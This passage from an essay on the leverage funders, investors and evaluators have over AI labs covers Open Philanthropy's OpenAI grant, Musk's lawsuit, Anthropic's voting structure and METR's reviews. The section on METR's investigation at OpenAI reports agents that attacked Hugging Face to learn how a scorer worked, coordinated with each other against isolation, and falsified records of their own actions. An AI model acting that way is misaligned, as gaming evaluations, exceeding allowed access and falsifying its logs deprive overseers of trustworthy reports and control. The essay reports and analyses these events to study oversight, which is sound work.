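Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two most suitable labs to work with. That judgment held up well, since OpenAI became a leader in the field. But the disclosure told readers about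 the conflict of interest without removing it.

### Was OpenAI paid in money or endorsement?

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, which some people thought was cheap because the grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) argued that the low price was the problem. If the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support. Hoffman worried that a year later, someone who didn't already follow AI safety and was deciding where to put resources would see the grant listed under AI safety and take it as an endorsement. He thought the endorsement would look like a consensus if Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety groups and kept quiet about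 OpenAI's faults.

One reader replied that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had no evident need for anyone's approval. She suggested it might have charged for the seat just to have an excuse to refuse other organizations. Another pointed out that pledged money isn't yet available to spend, and that the grant might be a trial that would lead to more. Hoffman answered that if OpenAI did need the money, the grant was helping to expand an organization he thought was making AI more dangerous.

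OpenAI's spending supports the point about pledges. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending that year was roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was closer to a third of OpenAI's annual spending than to 3%. That larger share weakens Hoffman's inference from the low price but strengthens his second objection.

A defender from Open Philanthropy's side later disputed that objection too, after rereading correspondence from the time and talking to Karnofsky. The defender said that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant, and would probably just have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner. The defender also said that Altman had been inviting Open Philanthropy to join, not pleading for help, and that young organizations commonly give board seats to major early backers. Critics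 found it odd that OpenAI would give up a seat if it had cheaper ways to raise money. They also argued that extra money pays for more experiments, any of which might produce the breakthrough that attracts larger investors.

In a later podcast interview, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He considered the grant neither one of Open Philanthropy's better ones nor one of its worse ones.

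### How the board seat ended

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their relationship in 2017. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year Karnofsky left. Some observers guessed that he had recommended her, but the published explanation of the grant mentions no right to name a successor.

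Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned. One critic cites the board's failure to remove him permanently as evidence that the grant achieved little. A defender replies that for several days informed people thought Altman might not return, so the investment could have been judged very differently. Others think buying the seat was sensible and the mistake was failing to protect it. The link between the grant and Toner's vote is too weak to give Open Philanthropy much credit or blame for the vote.

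It is hard to show that the seat changed anything before then. The defender from Open Philanthropy's side said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about them, but didn't name any decision that changed as a result. According to a secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy employee said the grant had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. That may be true, but outsiders can't give it much weight. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It could use a private answer to decide about renewal, but that wouldn't correct an endorsement that other people were relying on.

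The board seat may also have provided less information than one might expect. In 2022, someone raised OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with Karnofsky, who replied that he didn't know whether the company used them and hadn't signed one himself. OpenAI had begun threatening departing employees' equity in 2019, while he was a director with special responsibility for governance. Directors don't read every contract, and he may have been choosing his words carefully. But if he really didn't know, he had missed one of the main ways OpenAI discouraged criticism, despite visiting weekly and having a vote on the board.

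The harm from the endorsement is equally hard to measure. A critic of the grant thought, based on job boards and conferences, that the relationship had led people who cared about safety to work at OpenAI. Hoffman had predicted this effect, but the critic's view is only an impression, and some of those people may have done useful safety work there.

### Musk's threat to stop paying

Musk had more money at stake and made a more explicit threat. The January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) puts his donations at about $38 million, though some accounts give $44 million. He gave about $25 million of this in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. The rest paid for OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

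By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed more capital than donors would provide. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while the others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. On September 20 Musk wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman relayed a similar assurance.

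In private notes that Musk's lawyers obtained years later, however, Brockman wrote in November 2017 that he and Sutskever wanted OpenAI to become a B-corp, a profit-making company with a social purpose. He added that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they converted three months later it would have been a lie. He also wrote that they wanted Musk out, and that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from him.

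In the exit game's terms, Musk had a credible threat, and he did stop his quarterly payments. But he obtained only an assurance, and his cofounders gave up nothing by offering it. The threat also gave them a strong reason to find other funding. In his notes, Brockman called the moment their only chance "to get out from Elon."

Musk left the board in February 2018 but agreed to keep donating and advising. That year, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. In March 2019 OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, to which it moved all its employees and almost all its intellectual property. Four months later, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, about 26 times as much as Musk had given in total. By then, donors could no longer stop the change by withholding a few million dollars.

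### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024, and Microsoft later became a defendant. His central claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which exists when somebody gives property for a specific charitable purpose and means the recipient to be bound by it. A gift for an organization's general purposes doesn't create one. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, meaning it would share its technology freely. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that his donations had come without conditions. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, points out that Musk had no contract or gift agreement recording the conditions.

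OpenAI also argued that a donor had no right to bring such a case. For a long time only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, but the state's courts have gradually let others do so. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied partly on a case in which a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The money was to go to another medical school if the university didn't meet the donor's conditions. When the university failed to appoint a qualified person, the court let the donor sue.

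Rogers ruled in January 2026 that Musk could sue too, even though he had given through donor-advised funds, in which a sponsor legally owns the money and the donor only recommends where it should go. She left it for the trial to settle whether he had attached the two conditions to his donations.

The trial never settled whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Rogers accepted its verdict on May 18 and dismissed the claims. An expert for Musk had just begun to argue that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations.

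The cutoff for Musk's main claim was August 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he couldn't have known about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't answer either message, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new arm.

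Time limits on lawsuits are a serious difficulty for anyone who funds a lab that drifts slowly. In 2019 OpenAI still described itself as putting its mission ahead of profit, and it capped investors' returns, though the caps could exceed $250 billion in total. Suing then might have seemed unreasonable, but a donor who waited until the change was unmistakable could find that the time limit had passed. A funder who stays out of loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, can therefore lose their legal rights as well as their leverage.

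### Was Musk defending the mission?

Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped his funding when they refused, tried to merge it into Tesla and then abandoned it, expecting it to fail. He sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The company had earlier described it as baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

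There is good evidence for much of this account. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and Brockman complained in his 2017 notes that accepting Musk's terms would have taken away the others' ability to choose. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI under antitrust law in Texas, where Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a judge has set the trial for March 2027. But a self-interested donor can still have a valid complaint, and the assurances of 2017 and Brockman's doubts about them are in writing. A donor with purer motives and less money who had received the same assurances probably couldn't have paid for the lawsuit that made Brockman's notes public.

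### What the case means for other donors

Musk said he would appeal, though Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested this would be difficult. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, reports that he asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal before the court dealt with his remaining claims, mostly about competition. As of that review, which covers the case into August, the court hadn't granted that judgment and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. The court had also ordered the parties into mediation.

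The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI abandoned its donors' purpose or was free to do so. The January ruling is mildly encouraging for donors, but it came from a trial court and only allowed the case to go ahead. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that courts don't always treat written gift agreements as binding contracts, and that donors often have no right to sue over them. The group, which represents donors, has proposed laws in several states to give them that right. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

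A donor who wants to be able to enforce the purpose of a donation should therefore put that purpose in writing before giving the money, and act soon after the lab appears to breach it. Open Philanthropy would have had an even weaker legal claim than Musk, because its grant was explicitly for "general support". State attorneys general can enforce a charity's obligations when its donors can't, and two of them reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.

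### Mission-minded investors in Anthropic

Unlike donors, investors get a share of the company. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, and he has described such investments as a way to raise safety concerns from inside.

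Investors who care about safety have another reason to invest early, because a lab will take money from somebody and they are less likely than others to push it to release products quickly. Hoffman's objection to the OpenAI grant also applies here, since the money pays for another competitor in the race and the investor's name reassures others. An investor's name may reassure them more than a donor's, because the investor seems to have bet on the lab's success as well as its good intentions.

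Tallinn has remained willing to criticize the race. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked all labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab, including Anthropic, which he had helped to fund, announced such a pause. Owning part of the company evidently didn't silence him, but there is no sign that it made Anthropic more willing to do what he asked. He may have had more effect in private.

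### Voting after Anthropic's listing

Shareholders can't correct Anthropic's course by voting. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of stock that the company set out for its listing. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share, which the seven founders hold through a company of their own, carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Neither special share entitles its holder to profits.

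The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each was due to keep about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, which carries 1.6% of the total vote. Together with the special share, this gives the founders about 61% of the vote. An investor who owned 5% of the Class A stock, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, would have 2.5% of the vote. The founders could outvote all other shareholders combined without using their Class A shares.

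The voting power of Anthropic's founders doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, and issuing new shares can't dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this power lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that the aim was partly to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

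That protection could help safety. If most shareholders cared only about their return, like the selfish majority that Broccardo and colleagues describe, equal votes would let them replace directors who delayed a profitable model. Anthropic has also warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or give up business opportunities, so they can't reasonably complain if it does.

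But the structure blocks investors who want more caution along with those who want less. If the founders drift, shareholders have to rely on the trust. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, though a board majority it had chosen presumably could. The trustees aren't allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they have less reason than shareholders or founders to protect its price. They also have no money in the company to withdraw, and they have not yet publicly overruled the founders.

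Shareholders have one legal remedy. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets holders of as little as $2 million in shares sue to enforce that duty. They would rarely win, because the law protects directors whose decisions are informed, free of personal conflicts of interest and not wholly unreasonable. A lawsuit might still make documents public, as Musk's did.

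An unhappy shareholder can also sell. But at the valuation Anthropic reached when it went public, $1 billion of stock would be less than 0.1% of the company, and selling it to a willing buyer would hardly move the price. If Tallinn or Moskovitz sold and publicly gave safety as the reason, the explanation would matter much more than the sale.

### When lab shares pay for safety work

Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each stake is worth tens of billions of dollars, so the pledges could provide far more money than philanthropists have ever spent on AI safety. They could also make much of the field financially dependent on the success of a company it is supposed to scrutinize.

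Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, of which $8 billion is in one lab's shares, and is considering a campaign for a safety law that would lower the share price by 25%. If the campaign succeeds, the foundation will lose $2 billion, a fifth of everything it can give away. If it had kept only $500 million in those shares, it would lose $125 million, just over 1%. The law's merits are the same in both cases, but the larger stake gives the foundation a much stronger reason to persuade itself that the law is unnecessary. It might still support the law, since a donor who fears a catastrophe may think $2 billion a small price for avoiding one. But the stake could bias its judgment in the way Babcock and colleagues found in their bargaining experiment.

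Organizations that receive the money have a similar problem. An evaluator whose grants come from Anthropic shares may hesitate to publish a finding that would upset its donor and reduce its own future budget. Outsiders may discount a favorable finding even if the evaluator has been fair. Even if a donor promises never to interfere, the evaluator's budget would still rise and fall with the share price.

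Giving shares away doesn't necessarily transfer the votes either. Donor-advised funds hold about 4.6 million Anthropic shares that Dario Amodei can still vote through permanent authorizations called irrevocable proxies. The charities that eventually receive the money will benefit if the shares rise, but their interests won't affect how he votes. Donor-advised funds can also buy shares. One set up by Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering.

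OpenAI's nonprofit also has a conflict of interest, because it owns about a quarter of the company it is supposed to oversee. OpenAI has called the nonprofit one of the best-resourced ever. If the nonprofit's directors forced the company to slow down for safety, they would probably reduce the money available for their own charitable work.

A foundation can remove most of the conflict of interest by selling its lab shares soon after receiving them and spreading the money across other investments. It would give up little voice at Anthropic, because the votes there have little effect. The main drawback is that it may miss later gains. Anyone who had sold Anthropic shares in 2023 would have much less to spend on safety today. A foundation that keeps its shares can at least publish the size of its stake, let people who own no shares choose the grants, and set aside a fixed sum for the lab's critics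 so that their funding doesn't depend on the share price.

### What a funder can do before and after paying

Between them, Open Philanthropy and Musk had most of the tools funders usually have, but neither combined them in a way that could have kept OpenAI on a particular course. Once the money has been handed over, most of these tools work only if the funder arranged them beforehand.

| Tool | Before paying | After the lab changes course |
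|---|---|---|
| Installments | Agree what the lab must do before each payment | Withhold the part not yet paid |
| Written conditions | Name the purpose and what happens if the lab abandons it | Demand repayment or sue before the deadline |
| Reporting duties | Specify the figures and documents the lab must share | Discover the change early enough to respond |
| Board rights | Secure a vote, access to information and the choice of successor | Question managers and vote against them |
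| Public explanation | Publish the reasons for funding and the tests for success | Tell others whether the lab passed |
| Refusal to renew | State what renewal depends on | Decline to give more, and say why |

A funder who pays a grant in installments has less leverage after each payment. Open Philanthropy could still withhold $20 million after its first payment, $10 million after its second, and nothing after its third. A lab will compare the unpaid amount with what it could gain by changing course. Even if one installment had still been unpaid when Microsoft invested in July 2019, it would have equaled only 1% of Microsoft's investment. A funder who expects the lab to attract richer backers should ask for the most important changes first, while the lab still needs the grant.

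Written conditions last longer, but they have to describe something a court or an outside expert can check. A condition to "take safety seriously" would be useless. A condition that the lab spend a stated share of its computing power on safety research each year, counted by a method agreed in advance, would have avoided much of the later argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge. The donor in the Los Angeles case also named another recipient to get the money if the condition was broken, which is simpler than asking a judge to decide what a broken promise was worth. Redirecting money works best for an endowment that still exists. A lab may spend its grant on chips and salaries within a year, so a funder also needs to pay in installments or require repayment if the lab breaks the condition.

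Duties to report to donors matter most when drift is gradual. Musk said he hadn't known how much of the nonprofit's property had moved to the for-profit arm. A clause requiring OpenAI to tell its donors about any such transfer would have given him either the information or a clear breach to sue over. Notice would also have started the time limit for suing, making it harder for him to delay a lawsuit.

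Board rights can help a funder get information and argue in private, but directors must serve the organization and keep its secrets. A funder may therefore learn something alarming through its director and be unable to tell the public, even though its support helped the organization win the public's trust. Open Philanthropy could have reduced this problem by agreeing with OpenAI in advance that it would publish a short annual judgment on whether the partnership was working, without revealing confidential details. Its original explanation already contained suitable questions, such as whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk. If OpenAI had refused this term, as it might have, Open Philanthropy would have learned before paying that OpenAI wanted its endorsement more than its scrutiny.

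Refusing to renew a grant has little financial effect on a lab that has become rich. It can still change what other people believe, but only if the funder explains why it refused. Outsiders who see a grant lapse can't tell whether the funder was satisfied, disappointed or no longer needed. If the original grant made the lab look more trustworthy, the funder should be as public about ending its support as it was about giving it.

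## What can outside allies offer or withhold?

Outside allies can refuse to test a lab's models, send it recruits, do research with it or let it use their name. Unlike employees and funders, they can't strike or cut off its money. A refusal matters less when the lab can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

### What a lab would lose

Labs are finding it harder to do without independent evaluation. In their agreement with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and others pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each company can choose which. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR, and OpenAI has agreements with four organizations. A lab that lost one evaluator could therefore keep its pledge by turning to another. It would still have to explain the loss, especially if the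 evaluator was METR, which had assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If every credible evaluator refused, the lab would have serious difficulty keeping its pledge.

Losing a source of recruits does a lab little harm when it is hiring ordinary engineers, but safety researchers are scarcer, and some come from allied organizations. Of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni had helped found the evaluator Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI safety institute, according to Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI would struggle to replace such people if their former organizations persuaded others not to join.

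A broken research partnership usually does a lab less immediate damage, because it can still read and use the published work of people who refuse to work with it. The exception is work that no lab can do alone. For example, Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models easy to monitor, which required long discussions with outsiders whom competitors also trusted.

Credibility is the hardest of the four for a lab to replace, because an endorsement loses its value once people know the lab bought it. Losing credibility would hurt the lab most at a time like the autumn of 2026, when lawmakers were deciding how far to trust the companies. But the lab loses little if an ally leaves quietly.

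### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outsiders to trace the misbehavior to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI agreed to much less, giving two METR employees and a Redwood researcher two days on its premises and seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did between June 26 and July 13, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice. They began with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

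This access changed the public account of the attack. OpenAI had said its models were looking for test answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce them. The agents believed an automated scorer would disqualify them for cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also practiced falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is worrying because developers rely on these records to learn what their models did.

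The investigation did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

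The investigators admitted in a footnote to the report that they had worried their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI had not paid them, so money can't explain the pressure, but an evaluator that needs a lab's permission to return has a reason to be tactful even if the lab never asks for tact.

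One critic complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for having an independent investigation. The criticism is fair, because METR's involvement lent OpenAI legitimacy, but METR reduced the problem by publishing the terms, which let people with more power ask about them. In a September 9 letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited METR's findings and asked why OpenAI had supplied data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any requests (Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked whether the investigators had received data about a German website where other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He used the case to argue for his bill to make independent audits mandatory.

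### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had less access when it reviewed the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

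The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore greatly overstate how reassured the reviewers were.

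Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can read that conclusion but can't examine the examples. The reviewers also couldn't see what Anthropic had left out of the internal report.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. But if a lab can veto reviews, readers can't know whether it has blocked others.

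METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review was part of a larger assessment for which Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

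Anthropic used that right heavily in METR's accompanying study of how fast the company's research was accelerating. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious argument, because a safety review that helped competitors speed up would defeat its purpose, though the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially.

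Criticism from a cooperative evaluator can lead to changes. METR found the argument about automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report inadequate. By the time METR (2026) published that review in May, it had also written an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions to the public report. A better risk report is a modest result, since a lab can improve its argument without changing what it builds.

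### What Altman promised and what OpenAI delivered

On September 12 Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, matching Amodei's offer. Anthropic was the first to provide it, on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

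OpenAI announced its program a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. Their terms differ, and the table lists those that can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of internal risk teams | Varies; METR's scope is narrower than it had proposed, and Transluce sees only approved models and documents |
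| Talking to staff | Encouraged | Apollo and Transluce can talk to approved employees |
| What the company can hold back | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design, removed before publication | In Apollo's case, information withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |

Apollo's assessment lasts four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check whether OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. Both are useful, but an employee can usually follow a problem beyond the original question.

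Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom the company hasn't approved. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

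Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article lists come largely from the announcements themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, took a milder view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He was glad that credible organizations were doing valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow, but concluded that the program didn't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House agreement and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

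OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still provide what Altman promised, but it had not done so by early December. The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit METR's access, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Evaluators have a good reason to accept narrow terms, because their access can grow. METR's access at OpenAI, for example, grew from two days to six. But if a lab negotiates with each evaluator separately, it can choose whichever asks for the least. Evaluators would have more leverage if they all agreed to refuse work below certain minimum terms, much as employees do when they bargain together.

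### Recruits for OpenAI

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to help with major global problems, has sent applicants to AI labs through its job board for years. In July 2024, soon after OpenAI's exit papers became public, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the job board. He thought the company had been so manipulative and reckless that groups concerned about AI risk shouldn't give it free help. He accepted that some individuals might have good reasons to work there, but objected to an organization systematically steering talent to it.

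Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer, because the board was meant to help people find jobs where they could work on important problems or gain the skills to do so. 80,000 Hours had already stopped helping OpenAI recruit for roles outside information security and direct safety work, and after the exchange it reworded its disclaimers. It may have changed the policy since 2024.

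The compromise depends on being able to tell safety work from work that makes models more powerful. One critic of the listings doubted that new employees could keep to safety work. She thought OpenAI probably wouldn't order a committed safety researcher to work on capabilities, but many tasks fall in between, and she asked how often a junior engineer could refuse one before losing the job. A friend of hers had joined after careful thought, believing the work was good for safety, and had dismissed concerns that appalled him a few months after he left. She also considered the threat to employees' equity reason enough to stop listing any of the company's jobs.

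If 80,000 Hours removed every OpenAI listing, it would no longer appear to endorse the company. But OpenAI would lose very few of the engineers who build its products, since they can find the company without help. It would mainly lose applicants for its safety and security teams. If fewer cautious people applied, the lab could become less careful, as in the earlier example of a workforce that loses its worried members. Listing safety jobs but not capabilities jobs is a sensible response to that problem, provided that 80,000 Hours checks what its recruits end up doing.

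### Asking the attorneys general to intervene

The campaign over OpenAI's structure shows what allies can do when they have almost nothing to withhold. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. It needed approval from the attorney general of California, who oversees charities there, and the attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated. It also had to finish by the end of 2025 to receive the full $40 billion of a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The approval requirement and the deadline gave the attorneys general far more leverage than the campaigners had.

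In April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the plan. The coalition mainly worried that the nonprofit wouldn't get a fair price for what it gave up. Twelve former OpenAI employees also asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. On April 23, more than 30 people published an open letter to both attorneys general on a website called Not For Private Gain. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and nine former OpenAI employees.

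The signatories cared more about control than price. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports their argument that giving up control over advanced AI would violate the nonprofit's legal duty to the public and deprive the attorneys general of their power to protect the public's interest. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would become stronger because its resources would grow as the business succeeded.

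On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, saying it had heard from civic leaders and talked with both attorneys general. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in return for 20 concessions. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can demand safeguards or stop a model's release. The attorneys general also secured regular meetings with OpenAI and can sue if it breaks the agreements.

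The campaigners didn't get everything they wanted. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was supposed to control any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) that OpenAI built. Now the business can sell such AI like any other product, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The restructuring also removed the limits on investors' profits, though the nonprofit received a stake now worth close to $200 billion.

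It is hard to say how much of this the campaign achieved. A lawyer who took part believes public support gave the attorneys general the courage to challenge a powerful company. He has an interest in thinking so, but OpenAI's explanation in May partly supports him. The attorneys general had their own legal duties and hired independent financial advisers, so they might have resisted the first plan even without the letters.

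The settlement's value depends on whether anyone uses the powers it preserved. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review, found some encouraging evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice and had met no resistance. But the public doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

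The rest of the review is less encouraging. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious agent activity to the cybersecurity tests but advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about this before the Hugging Face attack. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaigners found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the business. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, although the agreements required that by late October a second director serve only the nonprofit. Paul Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board in September would meet that requirement if he doesn't also sit on the company's board.

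The attorneys general protected authority that private supporters could not have protected by themselves, but they can't make part-time directors use it. The campaigners still monitor the agreements, which is useful because the public and the officials may otherwise lose interest.

### Access Now's resignation

Campaigners on other AI issues faced a similar choice earlier. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind founded in 2016 to discuss responsible AI with academics and civil society. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, resigned from it in October 2020 after a little over a year as a member.

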